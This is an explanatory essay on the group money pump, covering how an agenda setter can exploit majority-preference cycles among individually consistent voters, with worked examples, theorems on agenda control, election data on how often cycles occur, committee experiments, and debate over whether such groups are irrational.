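# The group money pump: can a group whose majority preferences cycle be exploited?

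## How can a majority be led to pay for what it already had?

The group money pump is an argument that a group can accept a series of proposals, each by majority vote, that leaves every member worse off than if the group had refused them all. This can happen even if no member is confused or inconsistent. The argument combines two older ideas. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free, and decision theorists use it to argue that a rational person's preferences cannot run in a circle. A majority cycle is a pattern in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Together, these ideas raise the question of whether an outsider can exploit a committee, a market, a set of AI models or any other system whose choices come from several agents with preferences of their own, even when nobody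 could exploit the agents individually.

### One person whose preferences run in a circle

The money pump story comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). Mr. S. can have one of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full, because a $1,000 difference outweighs rank. The department head, who knows his preferences, charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move from associate to full. The head then offers, for a further payment, to make him an assistant professor again, which he prefers to being a full professor.

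Davidson and colleagues, who credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation, made a slightly different point. They argued that Mr. S. has no rational choice because, whichever job he takes, he prefers another. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept, and dates the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

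In the standard version, as Gustafsson sets it out, someone holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, and the person accepts both offers. The exploiter then offers A⁻ (A-minus), which is A with a fee deducted, in exchange for B. Since the person prefers A to B, there should be some fee small enough that they still prefer A⁻ to B. They accept, and end up with what they started with, minus the fee. This person is short-sighted ("myopic" in the literature), judging each offer as if it were the last. Someone who foresees the whole series may act differently.

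### Three voters and a fee

Cyclic preferences look like a defect in Mr. S. In a group they can appear without any defect in the members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic example in 1785:

- Voter 1 ranks A above B above C.
- Voter 2 ranks B above C above A.
- Voter 3 ranks C above A above B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is a different pair of voters, so three consistent rankings can produce a cycle. Schwartz points out in *Cycles and Social Choice* that a group of any size from three up, except four, can split into three factions with these rankings, each smaller than half the group, so that any two outvote the third.

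Suppose each voter values their first choice at $20, their second at $10 and their last at nothing. The group holds A. An agenda setter, who chooses the proposals and their order, offers three trades one after another, and each trade that passes costs every voter $1. The default, which stands if a proposal fails, is whatever the group holds at the time. The voters are short-sighted, so each votes for any trade that would leave them better off after the fee.

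| Trade | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C replaces A | −$21 | +$9 | +$9 | 2 to 1 |
| B replaces C | +$9 | +$9 | −$21 | 2 to 1 |
| A replaces B | +$9 | −$21 | +$9 | 2 to 1 |
| Total | −$3 | −$3 | −$3 | |

The group has A again, each voter is $3 poorer, and the setter has $9. Each voter gained a total of $20 from the two trades they supported and lost $20 from the one they opposed, so their net loss is the $3 in fees. The rankings haven't changed, so the setter can start over. The fee could also be larger. Supporters gain $10 from each trade before paying, so they would accept any fee below $10, and a single round could cost each voter almost $30.

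Deciding alone, none of the three voters would pay to get back to A. Voter 1 would keep A. Voter 2 would pay $2 to move from A to C and then to B, their favourite, and stop there. Voter 3 would pay $1 for C and stop.

The pump still works if only the supporters of a trade pay the $1. Each voter supports exactly two of the three trades, so each pays $2, all of it for trades they approved, and the group still ends where it began. The setter could also do to the majority what the one-person pump does to Mr. S, giving away the swaps to C and B and charging only at the end, when voters 1 and 3 prefer A⁻ to B.

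The three trades end in a unanimous loss, an outcome that every member likes less than one the group could have kept. This differs from the ordinary way majorities hurt people. Had the voting stopped once C replaced A, voter 1 would have been down $21 and the other two up $9 each. Had it stopped at B, voter 2 would have been up $18 and the others down $12 each. Those outcomes are roughly transfers between members, with total losses slightly larger than total gains. Objecting to them requires weighing one member's loss against another's gain, and people disagree about how to do that. After the return to A, nobody has gained anything, so an objection doesn't require that comparison. Whether such a loss shows that the group is irrational is a separate question.

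### Voters who only want more money

The voters in the example so far have different tastes, but a majority can also be exploited when all the voters want the same thing. Suppose three people share $90 equally, and each cares only about their own share. The setter proposes new divisions and keeps whatever part of the $90 each division leaves out.

| Division (voters 1, 2, 3) | Who gains from the change | Left in the group |
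|---|---|---|
| ($30, $30, $30) | | $90 |
| ($40, $40, $0) | Voters 1 and 2 | $80 |
| ($0, $45, $10) | Voters 2 and 3 | $55 |
| ($5, $0, $15) | Voters 1 and 3 | $20 |

Each change passes by 2 votes to 1, yet by the end each voter has less than the $30 they started with, and the setter has taken $70. At each step, the setter buys two votes with money from the third voter and keeps the rest. A voter who has just lost everything will support the next change for very little. Voter 1, who has nothing before the last vote, supports the final division to get $5.

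A greedier setter could take even more. Starting from the same equal split, the divisions ($40, $0, $49), ($0, $1, $50) and ($1, $2, $0) each beat the previous one by 2 to 1, which leaves the group with $3 of its original $90.

All three members can end up worse off only if some of the money leaks out of the group. If every proposal had to share out the full $90, majorities could go on unfairly taking money from one member after another forever, but they could never leave all three below $30, because three amounts below $30 cannot add up to $90.

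### McKelvey's theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, in a large class of cases, sequences similar to these are almost always available. He considered options that are points in a space with two or more dimensions. A point might represent a budget, with spending on schools along one axis and spending on roads along the other. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option lies closer to it (such preferences are called "Euclidean"). Suppose that for every option, some majority prefers another. Then for any two points x and y, there is a finite series of proposals that starts at x and ends at y, in which each proposal beats the one before it by majority vote.

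*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what else must hold for an agenda setter to use such a path. The setter must know every voter's preferences. The voters must vote sincerely, for whichever of the two options they like better, even when the difference is tiny. And the setter must be free to make as many proposals as the path needs, with the original default entering at the start. If all this holds, the setter can take the group from any default to any other point, even one so far from everyone that every voter would rather have kept the default.

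The requirement that no point is unbeaten nearly always holds in two dimensions. As Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, with an odd number of voters whose ideal points all differ, an unbeaten point must be one voter's ideal point, with the others' ideal points in pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. A slight change in one voter's ideal point can break this symmetry. If the options instead lie on a single line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite, majority preferences contain no cycle, and with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

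Miller also sketches the proof, which shows how the pump works. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Without the exact symmetry, the median lines do not all cross at one point. Wherever the group is, at least one median line has both the group's point and the centre of the voters on the same side. The setter finds the mirror image of the group's point across that line and proposes a point just short of it. The proposal is closer to a majority of the voters, so it wins, and it is also further from the centre than the group's current point. The setter repeats this with changing majorities, moving the group outwards. Once the group is far enough out, a majority will accept any point that is substantially nearer the centre, including the one the setter wanted from the start.

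The theorem establishes that a path exists, but how practical it would be to lead a real committee along it depends on how scattered the median lines are. The smallest circle that touches all of them is called the "yolk", and a single winning proposal can move the group outwards by at most twice its radius. When the yolk is small, reaching a remote point takes a great many votes, with proposals jumping back and forth across the space. Feld and colleagues conclude that outcomes of plausible agendas will probably stay near the centre. They also note that Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally brings in the original default last. Any other proposal must then beat the default in the final vote, so the result cannot leave everyone worse off.

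*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) drops the assumption about distances. It assumes only that voters' preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally, as is true of three people who each want a larger share of the same money. Under these conditions, an agenda can lead the group to virtually any point, "even Pareto dominated points", where another alternative would be better for some member and worse for none.

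### How often majorities cycle

With a fixed set of options such as A, B and C, a group can be pumped only if its majority preferences cycle, and such cycles are rare in large elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) examined surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, with an average of about 1,730 respondents each. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without an overall winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three options, including those below the winner, and found cycles in 5 of 8,099 sets.

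Ballots are a more direct measure than surveys, and they give a similar picture. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that 16 of 1,936 elections, or 0.8%, had no Condorcet winner, meaning no option that beat every other one head to head. These were 2 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian elections. Both American cases were cycles. In Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021, where roughly 10,000 people voted, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. A 2022 school board race in Oakland produced a cycle with margins of 46, 299 and 557 votes.

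Small groups may be more vulnerable to the pump. Todd and Volić also analysed 22,309 internet polls, most of them small, and 26% had no Condorcet winner. The pump needs a cycle among the top options, and 26% is an upper limit on the share of polls that had one, because ties can also leave a poll without a winner and are common when few people vote.

The theoretical literature gives much higher figures, but they are for a hypothetical "impartial culture", in which every voter picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. With three options, three voters then produce a cycle 1 time in 18, and a very large electorate does so about 8.8% of the time. Cycles become more likely as options are added. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026) cites a 1981 proof that, with many voters, the chance of one cycle running through all the options approaches certainty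 as the number of options grows. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (Pittel, 2025) reports a result by May that, for three voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of options.

Barbaro and Kurella could reject the hypothesis that voters rank at random for 1,422 of the 1,429 parties and candidates they tested. They also found that ideological distance strongly predicts how people rate parties. Voters seldom rank a party in the middle last, which is usually enough to prevent a cycle. In the 2017 Dutch election, narrow margins separated the three closest parties, but only about 5% of respondents held the one ranking that could have completed a cycle.

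The 0.8% comes from elections with a handful of options that parties and candidates had put forward for their own reasons, so it doesn't measure the chance that a group can be pumped. An agenda setter who writes the proposals does not have to wait for a cycle to turn up. When three selfish people divide money by majority vote, a cycle is always available, because two of them can vote to take whatever the third has.

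## Can voters who see the whole sequence coming avoid the loss?

The short-sighted voters in the examples so far accepted each proposal without asking what the setter would propose next. A foresighted voter ("sophisticated" in the literature) works out which final outcome each result of a vote would lead to, and votes for the one they prefer. Whether this foresight prevents the loss depends on the voting procedure, especially on whether the setter must fix the list of proposals in advance.

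To keep the working short, take the version in which the setter charges only at the end, $1 from each voter for going back to A. This adds A⁻ to each ranking, just below A:

- Voter 1: A, A⁻, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A, A⁻
- Voter 3: C, A, A⁻, B

All three voters prefer A to A⁻. The majority cycle is the same as before, and A⁻ has the same place in it as A, since voters 1 and 3 prefer A⁻ to B, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A⁻. Everyone knows these rankings, how many votes are to come, and that the others are foresighted too. They can then use backward induction, solving the last vote first, using that answer to solve the vote before it, and continuing back to the first vote.

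### A list fixed in advance

Under the amendment procedure, the group votes between each proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. Suppose the group holds A, and the setter announces the order C, B, A⁻ and must follow it.

In the last vote, A⁻ would beat B but lose to A or C. So in the vote before it, choosing B would lead to A⁻. If the group holds C by then, voters 2 and 3 reject B because they prefer C to A⁻. If it still holds A, all three reject B. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and A, which C wins. The group takes C, turns down B and A⁻, and pays nothing.

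A single person with cyclic preferences can avoid the loss in the same way. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) shows that someone who faces the standard pump and reasons backwards will trade A for C and then stop.

The setter can do a little better with a different list. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, point out that proposing B first and C second leads foresighted voters to B. If the voters reject B, C will beat A. Voters 1 and 2 foresee this and prefer B to C, so they vote for B. Ending at B benefits voter 2 at the others' expense, so not everyone loses.

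No fixed list under this procedure can reach A⁻. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast, presented at a conference in 1981 and published in 1984) shows that when voters are foresighted and the amendment list is fixed, the setter can reach only options that the original default does not cover. Option X "covers" option Y if a majority prefers X to Y and every option that beats X also beats Y. The original default, A, covers A⁻ because everyone prefers A to A⁻, and the only option that beats A, C, also beats A⁻.

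In the example, the group will leave A only if some proposal on the list eventually leads to C. Because the list is fixed, that proposal comes up whatever the group does, and it leads to C whenever it passes. Voters 2 and 3 will wait for it, or accept it when it comes, rather than end up with A⁻.

The same protection applies to every unanimous loss. If all voters prefer the default to option X, then anyone who prefers a third option Y to the default also prefers Y to X, so the default covers X. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, later worked out exactly which options foresighted voters can end up with under the amendment procedure.

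### A setter who responds to each vote

Ali and colleagues let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. The number of rounds is known, and neither the setter nor the voters can commit to future choices. Their opening example has four policies and three voters, whose rankings are the same as those above except for the letters. The setter ranks A⁻ first, then B, C and A, as someone who earned a little on every trade might.

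Suppose there are three rounds, and start from the end:

- With one round left, the setter proposes their favourite among the options that beat the default. A group holding A moves to C, a group holding C moves to B, and a group holding B moves to A⁻.
- With two rounds left, a group holding A ends with B. The setter proposes C, and voters 1 and 2 accept, because accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C. A group holding C ends with A⁻. The setter proposes B, and voters 1 and 3 accept, because accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B.
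- With three rounds left, the group holds A and the setter proposes C. Accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A⁻, so they accept.

The group therefore passes C, then B, then A⁻, as short-sighted voters would. Given their rankings, all three voters prefer the policy they started with to the one they end up with.

The votes are different, though. Short-sighted voters formed a new majority for each trade, while here voters 1 and 3 are the majority for all three. Voter 1 votes for C, their last choice, and voter 2 votes against B, their favourite.

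The group cannot keep A by refusing everything, because in the last round voters 2 and 3 would take C. The setter can skip the intermediate steps and propose A⁻ in the first round. Voters 1 and 3 accept, since refusing leads to B. The group then swaps A for A⁻ in a single vote, although every member prefers A.

### One person and a persistent exploiter

Ali and colleagues write about legislatures, but their example closely matches a money pump for one person. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz found a way to exploit someone who has cyclic preferences and reasons backwards. If the person refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it at the next stage. When there are three stages, the table below describes both that person's choices and the group's.

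| Round | Held | Offered | Final result if accepted | Final result if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A⁻ | B |
| 2 | C | B | A⁻ | B |
| 3 | B | A⁻ | A⁻ | B |

Every decision is effectively a choice between A⁻ and B. The person prefers A⁻, and so does a majority of the group. Rabinowicz proved that the person would trade at every stage, however many there were, as long as the payments never reversed the person's preferences. He assumed that the exploiter was persistent, but the setter in the group has a reason to persist, because if the group refuses C and still holds A, proposing C again is the setter's best move.

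Both cases also share a weakness, because backward induction assumes that people would keep reasoning correctly even after a move that correct reasoning forbids. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz note, someone who has irrationally refused the first trade might well doubt their own later choices. Similarly, if the group rejected C in the first round, the voters might wonder whether the others think as they had supposed. Voters 1 and 3 accept because of the prospect of ending with B, which would then be less certain.

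### Paying at the first vote

The successive procedure removes most of this weakness. The group votes on options one at a time and adopts the first to win a majority. Suppose the setter announces the order A⁻, B, C, with A remaining if all three fail. If voting reached C, voters 2 and 3 would vote for it. Voters 1 and 2 would therefore vote for B to avoid C, so voters 1 and 3 vote for A⁻ in the first round to avoid B.

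Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the one-person version, which they call the Upfront Money Pump. The exploiter offers to exchange A for A⁻, then A for B, then A for C, and stops as soon as the person accepts. The argument only needs to assume that people stay rational at points they can reach by rational choices. Suppose it were rational to refuse A⁻. The person would then still be rational at the next offer, and would take B instead of going on to C. Refusing A⁻ would therefore lead to B, which they like less than A⁻, so refusing would not be rational.

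A longer list can cause a much larger loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe one that would cost a person over a million dollars in a single trade, provided the person would always pay one cent more for the next option in the cycle. In the three-voter group, the supporters of each step gain $10, so each option on the list can cost every voter $9 more than the option that follows it. With 111 options, the group would accept A minus $999 each in its first vote.

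Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) pointed out in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that the reassuring results about foresighted voters assume amendment agendas. Congress often uses other kinds, and allowing for these gives agenda setters more influence, even over strategic voters. Ali and colleagues add that if the setter responds to each vote, the amendment and successive procedures lead to the same outcome.

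### When the setter gets everything

Ali and colleagues call a decision "manipulable" if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Their main theorem applies when there are finitely many options, nobody is indifferent between any two, and the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one. In that case, the setter gets their favourite from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable.

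In the three-voter example, a fee above $10 would break this condition. Voters 1 and 3 would then prefer B to A⁻, and the group would stop at B.

If proposals can include side payments, the condition always holds under any rule that gives no voter a veto. As long as some voter has something to lose, the setter can take part of it, keep some and divide the rest among the other voters, so that only the voter who pays has a reason to object.

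Side payments also make the process quick. Under a rule that requires q of n votes, the setter can do without the support of n − q voters in each round and take everything they have. The setter therefore needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, to take everything from everyone. That is three rounds for any requirement from a simple majority up to two-thirds, and n rounds if all voters but one must agree.

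In the example of the three people who share $90 equally, suppose that divisions are in whole dollars and that the setter favours lower-numbered voters when two divisions are equally profitable. The setter proposes ($31, $31, $0), then ($32, $0, $1), then ($0, $1, $2). In every round, refusing would eventually lead to ($32, $0, $1), and accepting leads to ($0, $1, $2). Voters 2 and 3 each gain $1 by accepting, so they vote yes in all three rounds and the setter takes $87. The foresighted voters are left with $3 in total, the same amount the short-sighted voters kept.

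When options are points in space, as in McKelvey's theorem, a decision in three or more dimensions is manipulable for almost any arrangement of ideal points. The setter can then reach their own ideal point even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter's ideal point is far from all of them. In two dimensions, a setter can lead short-sighted voters anywhere, but with foresighted voters the decision is not manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. A setter with a two-dimensional issue can therefore gain by adding a third issue, even one that is already settled to their liking.

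The order of voting is guaranteed not to matter only if one option beats all the others. Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that this protection has a drawback in committees that decide repeatedly and learn from the results. If a special-interest group can force its policy through once, the same condition guarantees that doing so will not make the committee choose that policy less often overall.

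### Deadlines and hidden preferences

The group ends with A⁻ partly because everyone knows which round is last. Ali and colleagues compare their result with work by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann on bargaining with no fixed end. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, voting stops when the group rejects a proposal or the setter proposes the current default. A group holding B would move to A⁻ and stay there, but a group holding C would refuse to move, because any move would end at A⁻ and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A⁻. So a group that starts with A accepts C and keeps it.

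With a deadline, the group could be left with B in the last round, and voters 1 and 3 accept A⁻ to avoid that. Without one, B is not a credible threat, because the setter would always go on from B to A⁻. In open-ended bargaining of this kind, the setter can only reach outcomes that a majority likes at least as well as the original default, which rules out a unanimous loss. A setter therefore has a reason to create a deadline, for instance by declaring a crisis. When the group is dividing money by majority vote, the deadline only needs to become known three rounds ahead.

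The theorem also assumes that everyone knows everyone's preferences and that all voters are foresighted. The setter's proposals would work equally well if all voters were short-sighted. Ali and colleagues leave open whether they would work in a mixed group, and suspect that the answer depends on which voters are short-sighted and in what way.

The three-voter example supports this. Suppose only voter 1 is short-sighted, and the others know it. Voter 1 will not vote for C while the group holds A, so the setter can no longer get from A to B in two rounds. If the group refuses the first two proposals, it ends with C. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A⁻, so they refuse. Voter 1's short-sightedness therefore lets the group avoid the unanimous loss, but the group ends with voter 1's last choice.

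### Why a promise to refuse is not enough

All three voters would be better off if they agreed at the start to refuse every offer, but without enforcement the pact would fail. In the last round, voters 2 and 3 would break it to get C. Knowing this, voters 1 and 2 would break it a round earlier, accepting C to end with B. Knowing that, voters 1 and 3 would break it in the first round to get A⁻. These pairs are the same three majorities that make up the cycle.

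A binding pact would prevent the loss. For example, voter 3 could deposit more than $10 with someone who would keep the money if voter 3 ever voted for a proposal. Voter 3 gains only $10 by moving from A to C, so they would refuse that move, and the group would keep A. This assumes that the setter does not reimburse the deposit. The voters might also disagree about which pact to make. Voters 2 and 3 would prefer a pact to take C and refuse everything else, but voter 1 could tempt voter 2 away with a pact for B, and voter 3 could then tempt voter 1 with a pact for A.

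The equivalent for a single person is what the philosopher Edward McClennen calls "resolute" choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute person cannot be exploited but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. Resoluteness is harder for a group, because in the last round voters 2 and 3 would each have to give up $10 and the benefit would go to voter 1. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs could weaken a setter.

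### Experiments with committees

Research on agenda control in real committees began partly with a flying club. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe how the club planned to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine were members with their own preferences and had a chance to shape the agenda. Their later experiments indicated that the club's decision was not an accident. Holt and Anderson (1999), in *Agendas and Strategic Voting*, turned the idea into a classroom exercise in which different agendas produce a voting cycle and wastefully high public spending.

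Voters can learn to look ahead. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) gave committees a fixed series of two-way votes. Participants were short-sighted at first and voted more strategically with experience. Keeping their preferences the same from one meeting to the next encouraged strategic voting more than publicly announcing how many voters had each set of preferences. Because the agenda was fixed, the experiment does not show whether experience would help against an agenda setter who responds to each vote.

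Cycles seem to do less damage when nobody controls the agenda. *Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2014) reviews a 1978 experiment by Fiorina and Plott with 65 committees of five people. Each committee chose a point on a two-dimensional grid, and each member earned more the closer it was to their ideal point. Any member could make a proposal or move to adjourn. In some committees every point could lose to another, which is the condition for McKelvey's theorem. Their decisions still clustered in one region, and varied less than half as much as those of low-paid committees that did have an unbeaten point.

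Palfrey also describes a 1991 experiment by Herzberg and Wilson in which every member paid a fixed fee, similar to the one in the pump, whenever a proposal passed. The results suggest that members looked ahead to what further changes might cost them. But this caution sometimes hurt them, because a few committees never left a starting point that was bad for everyone.

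## Does being exploitable show that a group is irrational?

In the three-voter example, every member prefers A to A⁻, yet the group can end up with A⁻ even when everyone votes with foresight. This result is bad for all of them, but calling the group irrational is a stronger claim, because people can also lose money through bad luck or to better-informed opponents without being irrational. Gustafsson sets out principles for inferring that a person is irrational from the fact that they can be exploited. Each principle faces a different difficulty when applied to a group.

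### Gustafsson's principles, applied to a group

The Principle of Unexploitability concerns someone who knows in advance every offer they will face. Suppose that only one of their available plans amounts to walking away from all the offers, and that it would leave them with A. Another available plan would leave them with A⁻, which they like less. Under the principle, it is irrational to follow the plan that leads to A⁻, because they would knowingly be paying for something they could have kept for free.

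A plan is "available" if the person can follow it intentionally from start to finish. Gustafsson assumes in the example that one person can do this, however tempting the later offers are. It is less clear that a group can. Voters 2 and 3 can refuse C in the last round, but they don't intend to, and voter 1 cannot form the intention for them.

Some critics say that even one person cannot secure A, because they cannot make their later self refuse. Gustafsson replies that the person's own cyclic preferences prevent this, and the argument is meant to show that those preferences are irrational. In the group, nobody has cyclic preferences, and Voter 1 cannot secure A because two other voters want something else.

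According to the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. The principle therefore applies even to people who never meet an exploiter. Gustafsson's idea is that there is no "rational luck", meaning that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on the situation you happen to be in. A group with a majority cycle could not defend itself by saying that agenda setters are rare.

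When applied to groups, however, the principle allows another kind of luck. Nobody could fault the three voters' rankings if they lived apart, but the same rankings form a forbidden combination once the voters sit on the same committee. The cycle would disappear if voter 3 came to prefer A to C. Voter 1 or voter 2 could also end it by changing their mind, but rationality doesn't require any of the three to change.

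One could instead blame the voting rule, since majority rule is exploitable for some combinations of voters' preferences. But other rules have drawbacks too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how voters rank those two, and preventing any single voter from dictating the result.

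The Borda count, which gives options points for their places on each ballot, shows what a group might have to give up. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A, B and C tie on 3 points each. If A⁻ is also on the ballot and the points run from 3 to 0, A gets 6, C gets 5, B gets 4 and A⁻ gets 3. The group now has a consistent ranking with A at the top, but only because someone listed an option that every voter likes less than A. A setter who favoured B could make B win by listing B⁻ instead.

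Gustafsson uses a third principle, Rational Decomposition, to argue that preferences must be complete. His argument against cycles doesn't need it, but it is useful for thinking about groups. According to this principle, if a person has rational beliefs and preferences but makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices must be irrational. Otherwise, he argues, there would be no point at which being rational would keep the person from completing the sequence.

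When one person has cyclic preferences, Gustafsson can say that the preferences are at fault. In the group case, each voter's ranking is consistent, and no foresighted voter could get a better result by voting differently. So either the sequence of votes is not irrational, or a group can be irrational without any fault in its members' preferences or choices.

### Arrow and Buchanan

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), the economist James Buchanan denied that a group has preferences that ought to be consistent. He argued that individuals have preferences, and that a majority "preference" only records how their votes came out. Calling the group irrational therefore treats it as a being that exists apart from its members. Buchanan also saw an advantage in cycles, because when majorities shift, none of them can impose its will permanently, and a society can try one option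 and later replace it.

Arrow replied in the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963) that there is reason to want consistency even if groups have no minds, because the final choice should not depend on the path taken to it. In the three-voter group, the choice does depend on the path. If the group votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A and C, it chooses B. The option held back until last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

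Buchanan's defence of shifting majorities works well for a group that moves among A, B and C, because each voter gets a turn at their favourite. It works less well for A⁻, which is nobody's favourite. Someone who recognises only the members' preferences can still object to A⁻, because all three members prefer A. Buchanan could hardly dismiss this objection, since in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) he and Gordon Tullock treated unanimous agreement as the test of whether a collective change is an improvement, and a change from A⁻ back to A would pass. Each voter therefore has a complaint about the procedure, whether or not the group is an agent, but that complaint doesn't imply that anyone reasoned badly.

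People may still have good reasons to keep a procedure that sometimes produces cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?*, conclude that the demand for consistency is powerful but not always overriding. Their exceptions include choices by or for a group, where a rule that produces cycles may be morally justified. They also discuss cases where an option's value depends on what the chooser rejected. The classical money pump does not apply in those cases, because getting A back after giving up B need not be the same as having had A all along.

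The three voters, by contrast, value A equally no matter how the group came to have it, and the pump works on them. The moral case for majority rule may outweigh the danger of being pumped, but it doesn't remove that danger.

A cycle is also harder to excuse when one person decides for the group. Gustafsson mentions a dedicated democrat who prefers whichever of two options most people prefer. If the people are divided like the three voters, the democrat's own preferences are cyclic. Gustafsson's principles then apply in full, because there is no doubt about who the agent is.

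### Groups that set out to be agents

Some groups do present themselves as agents. Companies sign contracts, and courts give reasons for their decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such a group can have beliefs and aims of its own, but must keep them mostly consistent to count as an agent. Majority voting does not guarantee consistency, even in factual judgements. List and Pettit call this problem the "discursive dilemma", and they generalised it in a 2002 paper. *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of their book, describes that paper as a main point of reference for a large literature.

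A standard example is a court that must order a defendant to pay if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Must pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority judgements are not. The court could solve this by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the third answer from them. It would then order the defendant to pay, although two of the three judges disagree.

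On this view, a committee whose majorities cycle may fail to be an agent, rather than being an irrational one. Buchanan could accept that for a committee that only settles disputes among its members. This defence is weaker for a company or a court, because outsiders rely on its decisions being consistent.

A group's consistent judgements may also fail to reflect what its members think. If the court derives its verdict from the first two answers, Judge 2 can save the defendant from paying by voting insincerely that the contract was invalid. The court's judgements would then be consistent, but only Judge 3 would believe all of them.

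### Two rational people who lose for certain

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), the philosopher David Christensen describes a sure loss that does not involve voting. As Easwaran and Stern recount in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, a husband thinks the chance of rain is 25%, while his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookie offers each of them a separate bet:

| | Husband | Wife | Couple |
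|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| No rain | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

The husband thinks he has a 75% chance of winning $1 and a 25% chance of losing $3, so he expects to break even. His wife thinks she is equally likely to win or lose $2, so she also expects to break even. Both accept their bets, and together they lose $1 whatever the weather.

A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Philosophers had used Dutch books to argue that one person's beliefs must fit together over time. Christensen objected that the same reasoning would require spouses to agree about the weather, even though they can rationally disagree.

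Darrell Rowbottom replied that a couple with shared money and every opportunity to talk would be irrational to keep making such bets. Easwaran and Stern mostly side with him. They argue that a group is under pressure to be coherent when its members share a goal and can coordinate, and possibly only to the degree that they do. Two politicians from the same party should therefore avoid taking opposite gambles that are certain to hurt the party. A politician and a donor who are legally barred from coordinating are not irrational if they end up taking such gambles.

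The three voters meet these conditions only in part. They have no common goal in choosing among A, B and C, but they all want to avoid the fee. Easwaran and Stern's account would therefore support some pressure on the group to avoid A⁻, provided the voters can coordinate. Talking may not be enough, since voters 2 and 3 would break an unenforced promise to keep A.

### Is even one exploitable person irrational?

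Rabinowicz showed that foresight does not always protect a person with cyclic preferences from exploitation, but he doubts that being exploitable proves the person irrational. He argues that we should judge preferences by their grounds as well as their consequences, and that a person's grounds for a cycle can be divided as an electorate's votes are. Someone who compares 100 options on 100 considerations might find that 99 considerations favour each option over the one before it, and 99 favour the first option over the last.

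Rabinowicz compares this with someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting a claim that the evidence supports. They are reasonable not to adopt those doubts now, but a persistent bookie can exploit the mismatch between their present and future beliefs. Rabinowicz admits the comparison is imperfect, because a person with cyclic preferences does not expect their judgement to get worse.

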